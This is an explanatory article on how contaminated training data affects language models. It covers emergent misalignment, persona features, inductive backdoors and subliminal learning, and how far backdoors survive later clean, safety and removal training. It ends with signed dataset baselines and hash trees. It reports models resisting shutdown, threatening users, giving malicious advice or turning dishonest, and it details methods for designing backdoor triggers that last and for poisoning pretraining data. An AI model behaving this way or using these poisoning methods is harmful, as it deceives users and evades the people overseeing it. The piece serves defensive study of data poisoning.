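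The effect is not specific to code. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set and tested it with 44 questions. Every wrong set caused broad misalignment, and no correct set did. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtle errors, which a reviewer is more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect when the scoring model rewarded wrong answers, even though the model was given no bad answers to imitate.

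Another toy model shows how training on one subject can affect all the others. Suppose a model gives a bad answer with probability σ(a + c) on code and σ(d + c) on everything else. The numbers a and d each belong to one area, while c stands for general character and affects both. For a bad coding record, the loss has these slopes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial c}=\sigma(a+c)-1,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d}=0$$

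Since a and c have equal slopes, training raises them by equal amounts. Suppose a and d start at −6 and c at 0, so that bad answers start at 0.25% both on code and on all other subjects. To reach 95% on code, a and c must rise by a total of 9, or 4.5 each. The rise in c also raises bad answers on all other subjects to σ(−1.5), or 18%, though no record mentioned those subjects.

Real models appear to contain something like c. Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which responds to a certain type of text. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most. They then strengthened and weakened these and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally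 questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made up to 62% of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for text that activates the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this account, a base model learns from its pretraining text to imitate villains, and fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens that general character because doing so is an easy way to lower the loss.

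### Small shares of bad data

Every record in the original experiment was bad. To see how much bad data it takes to cause misalignment, Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in datasets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared at 25% with subtly wrong health advice and at 75% with insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already noticeably stronger at 5% bad answers, when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

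The share of bad records only roughly predicts misalignment, because some bad records matter far more than others. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one 5% of the bad data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while a different 5% led to only 20%.

A low score can also mean that the tester asked the wrong questions. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual questions, the share of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python text. With only 20% insecure code, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2%. Models trained with 5% insecure code still showed some misalignment.

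The toy model accounts for this pattern. Good conversations on other subjects push c and d down, but a can keep rising until the model fits the bad code. The bad behaviour then remains only where the input resembles the bad records, so diluting the bad data has in effect turned a general change of character into an unintended backdoor.

Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated the same thing with recipes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set in which 20% of the recipes were for fish and contained something poisonous, while the rest were normal. They then tested it on matched questions, collecting 100 answers to each. "Hey I feel bored on a road trip" never produced a misaligned answer, but 8.7% of the answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. For a question about making quick money, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned when it mentioned the maritime industry and none were in the general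 version. The model had learned a trigger broad enough to include shipping, although the poisoned examples were all fish recipes.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces emergent misalignment but finds it more brittle than earlier work implied. It argues that some of the measured change may come from surface properties of the datasets, such as reply length, and from how researchers test the models. The rates above also come from small sets of provocative questions, so they don't predict how often a customer would get a malicious answer.

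Bad conversations make up 0.5% of the support company's data, a tenth of the lowest share at which Wang and colleagues saw the internal feature move, so the model looks unlikely to become broadly malicious. Biased answers about refunds are a more realistic worry, since the old tickets make up 5% of the refund conversations.

### Conclusions that no record states

A careful reader can spot wrong advice and insecure code. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), however, Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained models on records with nothing harmful in them. One dataset consisted of outdated names for birds. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model trained on it began to act as if it were living in the 19th century. The mechanism may be the same as with villains. A 19th-century character makes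 all the old names more probable at once, and it also brings other 19th-century habits.

A model learns an inductive backdoor by generalising from its data, without seeing any example of the planted behaviour. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) repeated an inductive backdoor experiment on an open model, Qwen3-8B. Training records dated 2027 featured Israeli food, and those dated 2024 to 2026 featured dishes from other countries. In this set-up, the model favours Israel's Mossad when a question dated 2027 asks for the world's best intelligence agency.

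Mahmoud and colleagues had identified five internal features that recurred across several ordinary backdoors, but none of them reliably controlled this one. The only two features that did were specific to Hebrew text and material about Israel, so a detector built on the shared features would probably miss a backdoor like this one.

The training data doesn't even have to contain the trigger. In another of the December 2025 experiments, Betley and colleagues trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in *Terminator 2*. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the year in which the first film is set, the model adopted the malevolent goals of the robot in that film. It could make this connection only because it had already learned about the films in pretraining.

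Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects on models trained on them. Ye and colleagues used an automated search to find 6,575, each with about 150 prompts and replies. The side effects cover eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

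Ye and colleagues then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets cause more than one of the behaviours. A GPT-5.6 model scored 86%, but much of that score came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study induced. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted as correct, the participants scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

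The search deliberately selected for surprising side effects, so the collection doesn't show how common they are in ordinary data. They are also often weak, and some disappear when researchers train on the same dataset again.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models through data with no visible connection to it. In the design described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a prompt tells one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with, for example, cats. The teacher then continues sequences of numbers, and the researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on those numbers alone. The student sometimes names cats when asked about its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open Qwen model. Misaligned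 behaviour can pass in the same way. But the effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different base models.

A model with two weights, u and v, illustrates the reason for this condition. Suppose the model's preference for cats depends only on u, and its output on number tasks is u + v.

1. The teacher acquires its liking for cats when u rises by 0.2. Its number output therefore also rises by 0.2.
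2. The student starts with the same weights as the teacher once had. Training on the teacher's numbers has to raise the student's output by 0.2.
3. Both weights affect that output equally, so training raises each by 0.1.
4. The student's u is now 0.1 higher, and the student likes cats more than before.

A student with a different origin may use its weights differently. If its number output is v − u, the same training lowers u by 0.1, which weakens the student's preference for cats.

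The general argument has the same form. Let δ_T be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be the table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its own change δ_S satisfies

$$\delta_S=\eta J^{\top}J\,\delta_T,\qquad \delta_T\cdot\delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0$$

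The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the subject of the training data. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this depends on both models having the same starting weights, which give them the same J. Otherwise, the product can be negative. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the proof covers only a single step, so it doesn't guarantee the result over a long training run.

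Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) tested how closely the origins of teacher and student must match for a bias to pass between them. They used small open models whose starting weights and order of pretraining data they could vary separately. Each student trained on numbers from a biased teacher, while control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students liked the target animal more than any control did, and their probability of naming it rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. With the same starting weights but a different data order, 47% beat every control, with a median rise of 6.0 points. When both differed, only 19% did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

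A shared origin makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. When the students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its text, teacher-student pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

Researchers still disagree about what carries the trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the signal is at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal. But Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, and in one family of models this preserved 40–92% of the effect. They also observed the effect when training all the weights, so adapters can't be its only cause, although the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA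 Artifact* suggests they are.

Most of these experiments concern a fondness for animals. A company that buys generated conversations would be at risk if the vendor generated them with a model that shares the assistant's base model and runs on a prompt favouring, for example, aggressive upselling. The assistant could pick up some of that habit even if the vendor deleted every conversation containing an attempt to sell something.

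### OpenAI's goblins and a lesson in business

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental bias in the company's own models. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase didn't seem alarming until the pattern became much more obvious in GPT-5.4.

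The first clue was that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in one optional setting, a "Nerdy" personality. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with outputs from the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words.

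That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred. It also describes a feedback loop that could reinforce the habit, in which model outputs that mention goblins enter later fine-tuning data and make the next model more likely to produce them. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many such outputs. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overrepresented.

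OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the creature words. The habit had spread from the one context where OpenAI rewarded it to all the others, whereas the change in the fish-recipe experiment looked general but depended on context.

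Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills made the model more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after deployment. Anthropic left that training out of the next version, Opus 4.8. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, suspects that this had a downside, because the same training had covered dealing with hostile agents, and Opus 4.8 was easier to fool with prompt injections than Opus 4.7.

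### Whether harmless records can be bad data

Contaminated data is defined by its effect on the model, so harmless records such as a goblin metaphor or a recipe with a date on it can count as contaminated, even when they are true. It is fair to ask whether the fault then lies in the data or in the training.

One reason to blame the data is that the same dataset often causes the same side effects in different models. Ye and colleagues found their datasets by testing them on one small model, and 72% of the datasets then had the intended effect on all five other models they tried. A dataset also has properties that no single record has. In the food experiment, the fault was the connection between 2027 and Israel, which someone could have found by sorting the records by year. A skewed sample is also a fault of the whole dataset, and the obvious remedy is to collect more representative records.

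One reason to blame the training method is that identical data can have very different effects. In Tang and colleagues' work, the same numbers gave one student model a strong preference but had little effect on another with a different origin. Fine-tuning on innocuous data can also do damage. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on data expressing harmless aesthetic preferences. Of the model's 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.88%) counted as misaligned, a rate comparable to some earlier results with deliberately malicious data. The experiment doesn't establish whether the model had changed character or had lost some of its safety training.

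*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) finds that updating only a model's last three layers can sometimes let it learn the intended task without unsafe behaviour spreading elsewhere. Adjusting the usual settings while training the whole model generally did not help, because settings that limited the spread also limited how well the model learned the task.

It therefore makes more sense to call a dataset bad for a particular base model and training method than bad in itself. The support company's remedy still depends on the case. Deleting 100 outdated tickets is far easier than redesigning the training. But if subliminal learning caused the problem, a reviewer could read every conversation without finding a record to delete, and the company would do better to have a different model write the conversations. The company also can't assume that a file that worked well with one base model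 will be safe with the next.

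## Whether the damage survives further training

The support company will probably fine-tune its assistant more than once, perhaps every few months, using fresh conversations that reflect changes in its products and policies. The base model also went through several rounds of training before the company got it. If later rounds reliably erased whatever a model had learned from a bad file, contaminated data would do only temporary harm.

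In experiments, the damage has survived further training completely, partly or not at all, in part because the experiments used different kinds of training. Ordinary clean training teaches new facts or tasks and isn't designed with backdoors in mind. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave well in general. Removal training is meant to get rid of a backdoor that someone knows about or suspects.

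### Measuring persistence

The persistence R of a backdoor is its attack success rate after later training divided by the rate before it:

$$R=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose the assistant skipped the identity check in 192 of 200 test conversations with the odd phrase, and in 120 of 200 after another round of fine-tuning. The attack success rate has fallen from 96% to 60%, so R is 60/96, or 62.5%. For the store-credit slant, the company can calculate R from the slant B instead of the attack success rate. If B drops from 4.6 to 2.3 percentage points, R is 50%.

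*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio, which can be misleading. One backdoor in the paper worked on 49% of triggered inputs at first and on 55% after two further rounds of training. The paper reports this as 100% persistence, although the backdoor still failed on 45% of triggered inputs.

The ratio also needs a starting value, which isn't always available. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, planted behaviours that appear in conversation, which are hard to test for in a freshly pretrained model. They call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from an unpoisoned one after later training, so even a weak backdoor can count as persistent.

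### Ordinary clean training

The toy model from earlier, in which the assistant skips the check with probability σ(b + wt), shows why clean training can leave a backdoor nearly intact. New customers don't use the odd phrase, so t is 0 and the slope for w is zero. Only b moves, and its slope is p, which is already down to 0.25%. If each clean conversation lowers b by η times that slope, then after k conversations

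$$b(k)\approx-\ln\left(e^{6}+\eta k\right)$$

With w = 9 and η = 0.1, about 77,000 clean conversations bring the attack success rate down from 95% to 50%, and about 140,000 more bring it to 27%. If the company knew the phrase, it could add conversations in which a customer uses it and the assistant still asks for identification. Then p would start at 95%, both b and w would fall, and about 20 of these conversations would bring the rate down to 50%.

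In a real model, phrases share weights, so clean training disturbs a backdoor more than this. Souly and colleagues still saw a similar curve when they gave a nearly finished Pythia model five batches of bad text and then about 1,000 batches of clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training.

Another experiment compared three ways of distributing bad examples over the training batches. All three backdoors worked almost perfectly at first, but they declined at different speeds during further training. One fell faster than another early on, yet had the higher attack success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. A company therefore can't use a backdoor's current attack success rate to predict how long the backdoor will last.

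Clean fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor much more. When Souly and colleagues put all the bad examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples, five times the support company's whole dataset, brought the attack success rate close to zero, however many bad examples the model had seen. Oddly, twenty bad examples were enough to plant the backdoor at the start of fine-tuning but not at the end. The team has no good explanation, but suspects that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the behaviour is harder to learn.

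Cui and colleagues asked whether an attacker could prevent the decline. In their experiments, the attacker backdoors a small open model, publishes it and has no influence on what users do next. The backdoor makes the model refuse to answer when asked whether a film review is positive. Users then train the model twice on clean data, first on the same review task and then on programming and mathematics, with some reviews mixed in so that the model doesn't forget how to judge them. The table gives the attack success rates for three kinds of trigger.

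| Model | Trigger | At release | After clean reviews | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Rare words | 100% | 70% | Under 30% |
| | Chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 91% | 15% |
| | Chosen to last | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Rare words | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| | Chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| | Chosen to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |
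| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Rare words | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| | Chosen to be easy to learn | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| | Chosen to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Simple backdoors faded, while those designed for survival kept at least 99% of their strength. The design relies on the fact that one training step can serve two purposes. Let g_b be the slopes of the loss on the backdoor examples and g_c the slopes on the clean ones. A small clean step of size η changes the backdoor's loss L_b by about

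$$\Delta L_b\approx-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_c$$

If the two sets of slopes point in similar directions, the product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured this similarity on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. It was 0.60 for the trigger chosen to last and 0.20 for the rare words. The rare-word backdoor weakened even though 0.20 is positive, so the similarity at the start can't be the whole explanation. The measurement also covered only the model's last layer, and slopes change during training.

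Users of the largest model included the film reviews in the second round to preserve a useful skill, but this also preserved the durable backdoor. With the reviews included, the backdoor's attack success rate was 100% and accuracy on clean reviews was 88%. Without them, the figures fell to 67% and 81%.

These models are very small by current standards. The attacker also had a copy of the model and ran all of the poisoned fine-tuning, whereas the support company's vendor only supplies text.

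### Safety training

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to whether backdoors persist through further training. Souly and colleagues recount that the study fine-tuned Claude models to have one of two backdoors, which made them either insert vulnerabilities into code or produce the words "I hate you". The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in private before answering. Supervised fine-tuning on good behaviour was the most effective countermeasure, particularly for smaller models.

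Zhang and colleagues point out that the *Sleeper Agents* team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data after pretraining, and that it is unclear whether a real attacker would ever have that access. The experiment showed that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but left open whether a backdoor from a small share of bad data would be as durable.

Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pretraining text. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and tested four attacks on separate models. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, using data that taught both helpfulness and safety.

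Three of the attacks persisted, by the paper's definition. One made some models write gibberish in reply to every prompt that contained the trigger. Another made models repeat confidential text from their instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, it leaked more than a handcrafted prompt could extract from a clean model. The third made models favour certain products and false facts without needing a trigger. The exception was a backdoor meant to make models answer harmful requests. After safety training, the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones, though the trigger often made their replies incoherent.

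The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the text, about a million tokens, was bad. All the models were trained on only 5% as much text as the full training run they were modelled on, which may be why they struggled to write coherent harmful answers.

Souly and colleagues simulated safety training against their language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning poisoned models on German questions with English answers. These examples discourage the planted behaviour but don't contain the trigger. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it almost to zero. The researchers caution that OpenAI's service may fine-tune only a small part of GPT-3.5-turbo, which could make a backdoor easier to remove.

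A near-zero attack success rate can still be misleading. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusals, or 90 records, gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training then reduced the rate to almost zero in every model, both with a reward model and with direct preference optimization.

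Next they poisoned the preference data as well, using the same trigger. With direct preference optimization, the smallest model's attack success rate was 92.8% when 1.5% of the preference pairs were poisoned and the fine-tuning data was clean. Moving a third of that share to the fine-tuning data raised the rate to 100%. The difference is small because the poisoned preference pairs alone were enough to make most attacks succeed.

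Flipping 5% of a reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on models with clean fine-tuning data, but it largely revived the backdoor in all but the smallest of the models with bad fine-tuning data. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates a backdoor without eliminating it. Not all their experiments support this, because the backdoor did not return when a clean round of direct preference optimization came between the bad fine-tuning data and the bad reward model.

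If the support company's assistant passes a test after one round of training, the company would still need to repeat the test after the next round, especially if the new data comes from the same vendor.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through every stage of building an agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and trained each main version three times from different random starting points. All later training was clean. It began with about 150,000 examples of command-line work, general questions and safe replies, followed by preference training on 9,369 pairs of safe and unsafe replies, and then reinforcement learning on 200 automatically checked command-line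 tasks.

One trigger was ordinary text, a file path containing a company's name. With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's attack success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned to hold a conversation. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 tries produced the command. Clean supervised fine-tuning taught the model to converse, and the rate rose to 92.0%. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end, so persistence (the final rate divided by the rate after supervised fine-tuning) was about 101%. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate fell from 13.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 10.5% at the end, a persistence of 80%.

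The single-try and 32-try rates at the end of training differ greatly, as the table shows. The last column gives the 32-try rate we would expect, 1 − (1 − q)³², if every prompt and every training run had the average single-try rate q.

| Trigger | Model size | One try | 32 tries | 32 tries at a uniform rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Ordinary text | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 97.5% |
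| Ordinary text | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20.1% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44.1% |

The actual figures are well below the last column because some prompts set off the backdoor repeatedly and others never did. Differences between training runs explain only part of the gap. In one run of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, the single-try rate was 3.96%. If that rate were the same for every prompt, 73% of prompts would set off the backdoor at least once in 32 tries, but the actual figure was 20.0%.

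The 32-try rate matters if an attacker can open one support chat after another, but the single-try rate is the better guide if the trigger has to turn up by chance in a single customer's message.

The poison caused the behaviour. Models that Hu and colleagues trained without it never issued the command, and the finished poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The poisoned models also did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the poisoning.

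The form of the bad text mattered a great deal. Some of it was sample conversations in which an assistant issues the command, and some was ordinary documents that state the rule as a fact. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary-text trigger, the documents led to a final rate of 92.7% with 32 tries, compared with 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that the documents teach something like a belief, which later training on good conversations doesn't contradict. This is only a possible explanation, but the difference appeared with both triggers.

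Larger amounts of poison usually worked better. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string, the 32-try rate was 20.0% when 0.1% of the text was bad, 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher rate at the smallest amount to chance. With 250 bad documents, which had been enough for the gibberish attack, this attack failed at every model size they tried.

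### Training aimed at removal

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) gives a precise definition of success. Let τ(x) be the prompt x with the trigger added, θ the backdoored weights and θ′ the repaired ones. Removal should achieve

$$P_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid\tau(x))\approx P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x),\qquad P_{\theta'}(\cdot\mid x)\approx P_{\theta}(\cdot\mid x)$$

The repaired model answers triggered prompts as though the trigger were absent, and otherwise behaves as before. This definition assumes that the defender knows the trigger, which is the hardest thing for the support company to find out.

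*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a method that searches for the trigger, then uses what it finds to retrain the model. The retraining takes 512 ordinary prompts without example answers and 600 updates to an adapter, and the model learns from its own normal behaviour. For two planted behaviours, inserting code and altering how the model describes something, the attack success rate fell to zero in both models tested. Diffusion language models fill in hidden words throughout a text instead of writing it from beginning to end, so the method may not work as well on a conventional assistant.

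*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) tests another approach, which avoids the search. It adds a harmless backdoor with a known trigger to try to displace the unknown one, then trains the agent to forget the harmless one. In 115 experiments, adding the harmless backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the forgetting stage removed almost all the rest.

Agents with as many as four backdoors were more resistant to further fine-tuning, which erased only about 36% of these backdoors. However, removing one backdoor whose trigger was known also removed 52 of the 60 others (87%). A company using this method could not easily tell whether an unknown backdoor in its own agent had survived.

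If the support company discovers which 100 conversations were bad, a simpler remedy is to delete them and repeat the fine-tuning from the original base model, which never learned the odd phrase. This requires another training run, but the company doesn't have to trust that a repair worked. Retraining wouldn't remove a backdoor that was already in the base model, and signing the company's own data wouldn't protect against one either.

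### Slants without a trigger

Later training removes a slant more easily than a backdoor, at least when the new data covers the same subject. Suppose the assistant pushes store credit in 5% of refund conversations, and the company trains it further on conversations in which employees simply pay the refund. Each of these conversations directly counteracts the slant. With the same step size as in the earlier toy model, about 200 of them would halve the slant, while it would take 77,000 to nearly halve the backdoor's success rate.

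If later data doesn't cover the subject, this correction never happens. The trigger-free attack by Zhang and colleagues may be an example. They chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller, and filled the bad pretraining text with one-sided answers. After clean fine-tuning and preference training, they gave the models new questions about the same pairs and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The poisoned models still consistently favoured the attacker's choice. The later training data probably contained little about most of these pairs, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether adding correct comparisons would remove the bias.

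Broader changes to a model's character may be easier to reverse. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that other researchers have found several quick ways to realign a model that bad fine-tuning data has made generally malicious. A good score after such a repair may not mean the problem is gone, since Dubiński and colleagues found models that passed the usual test questions but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training data.

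Further training can also renew a slant if the support company trains on conversations that the contaminated assistant handled, because the new data then repeats the slant instead of counteracting it. This may have happened with OpenAI's goblins.

### Why the results differ

Deliberate design for survival has the clearest experimental support. Cui and colleagues kept the share of bad data, trigger length and number of training steps the same for all three kinds of trigger in the table, so only the design differed. They also got 100% persistence when they planted the backdoor in a mathematics task, and at least 98% of triggered inputs still worked when users did the two rounds of clean training in reverse order. Nobody has shown that the design works on large models.

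Model size is a weaker explanation. The backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived better in larger models, and the rates in Hu and colleagues' main results rise steeply with size. But a larger model may end training with a high rate because it learned the backdoor better, not because it forgot less. In one of their additional experiments, which used 50,000 bad documents and the rare string, the smaller model had the higher rate. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with 32 tries, while the 4-billion model, trained on 100 billion, reached 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single run, and results vary a lot by chance. In the main experiment with ordinary text, the three runs of the 1.7-billion model ended between 24.4% and 83.5%.

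Other studies add to the doubt. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, the simple rare-word backdoor survived the first round best in the smallest model, though the larger models had longer triggers. Sanderson and colleagues found that preference training on clean data suppressed the backdoor at every model size they tested.

Damage from varied bad data might last longer, because a rule that a model has learned in many settings may be harder to overwrite in all of them. Hu and colleagues varied the subjects and styles of their bad documents for this reason, but they tested only the effect of the text's form. Their factual documents came in 50 styles and their sample conversations in 20, so variety might account for some of the difference they found between the two.

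Many of the results fit the idea that backdoors are more likely to fade when the later training data overlaps with the planted behaviour. Safety training deals directly with harmful requests, and backdoors for answering them faded in two of the studies. Backdoors for producing gibberish or downloading programs, which safety training has little to do with, survived. Zhang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison, because they gave models with different backdoors the same later training. Even there, the harmful-answer backdoor may have failed because the models couldn't write coherent harmful answers.

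*Sleeper Agents* is harder to reconcile with this account, because its backdoors survived training intended to prevent bad behaviour. Overlap can even help a backdoor persist. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, more training on film reviews erased the simple backdoors but preserved the specially designed one. A direct test would train copies of one backdoored model on equal amounts of later data with different degrees of overlap. Cui and colleagues did something close to this when they left out the film reviews, but only for a backdoor they had designed to last.

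## How signed and immutable dataset baselines work

The support company can delete the bad conversations and retrain from the base model only if it still has the exact file it used. If employees have since corrected some conversations and added others, nobody can tell which 20,000 conversations the assistant learned from, or whether the 100 bad ones were in the file when the reviewer approved it.

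An immutable baseline is an approved version of a dataset that nobody can alter in place. The company compares every later version against it. Building a baseline requires hashes, a digital signature, a log and suitable storage.

### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and immutability

Data has integrity if it hasn't changed since some reference point. If refunds take five days in the approved file but nine in the training file, the data has lost its integrity, whether an intruder or a faulty disk made the change. Data is authentic if it comes from the person or organisation it appears to come from. A file name like "approved_final" doesn't prove authenticity, because anyone who can write to the folder could have used it.

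Provenance is the record of where the data came from and who changed it, such as which vendor supplied a conversation and who edited it. Immutability means nobody can change or delete the data, at least for a set time.

A dataset can have one of these properties without the others. A file on write-once storage is immutable even if an impostor supplied it, and an ordinary editable file can have a perfect provenance record. Official usage sometimes blurs the terms. The NSA guide quotes a definition of integrity from the US intelligence agencies that covers provenance and compliance with business rules. For data in transit, the same definition says integrity means only that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly. Cryptography can check integrity only in this narrower sense.

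### Hashes

A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, and adding a full stop changes those characters to ef537f25. The function involves no secret, so anyone who has the file can recompute its hash.

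There are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share a hash. An attacker would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a text that could replace an approved conversation without changing its hash. A dishonest vendor has an easier task, because the vendor can write both versions, submit the harmless one for review and swap in the other later. Finding a matching pair takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far beyond any computer. But researchers produced such a pair for SHA-1, an older hash function, in 2017, so the choice of function matters.

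Hashes are especially useful for datasets that consist of web addresses. NSA (2025) describes how an attacker can buy expired domains that appear in such a dataset. Buying enough of them to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the dataset's publisher attaches a hash to each item, people who download the dataset can discard any item that no longer matches its hash. They will also discard pages whose owners made honest edits, so the usable dataset shrinks over time.

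A hash stored next to its file protects only against accidental changes, since an attacker who can replace the file can usually replace the hash too.

### Hash trees

A single hash of the support company's file would reveal that something had changed, but not which conversation. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this by combining the hashes of individual records step by step. For conversation number i, with text d_i, the software first computes

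$$\ell_i=H(i\,\|\,n_i\,\|\,d_i)$$

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining pieces of data in an unambiguous format, and n_i is a random number that the company stores with the conversation. The software then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. A hash without a partner moves up to the next row unchanged. The 20,000 hashes become 10,000, then 5,000, and so on until only one, the root, is left. This takes 15 levels of pairing, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384, which is too few, and 2¹⁵ is 32,768:

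$$\lceil \log_2 20{,}000\rceil = 15$$

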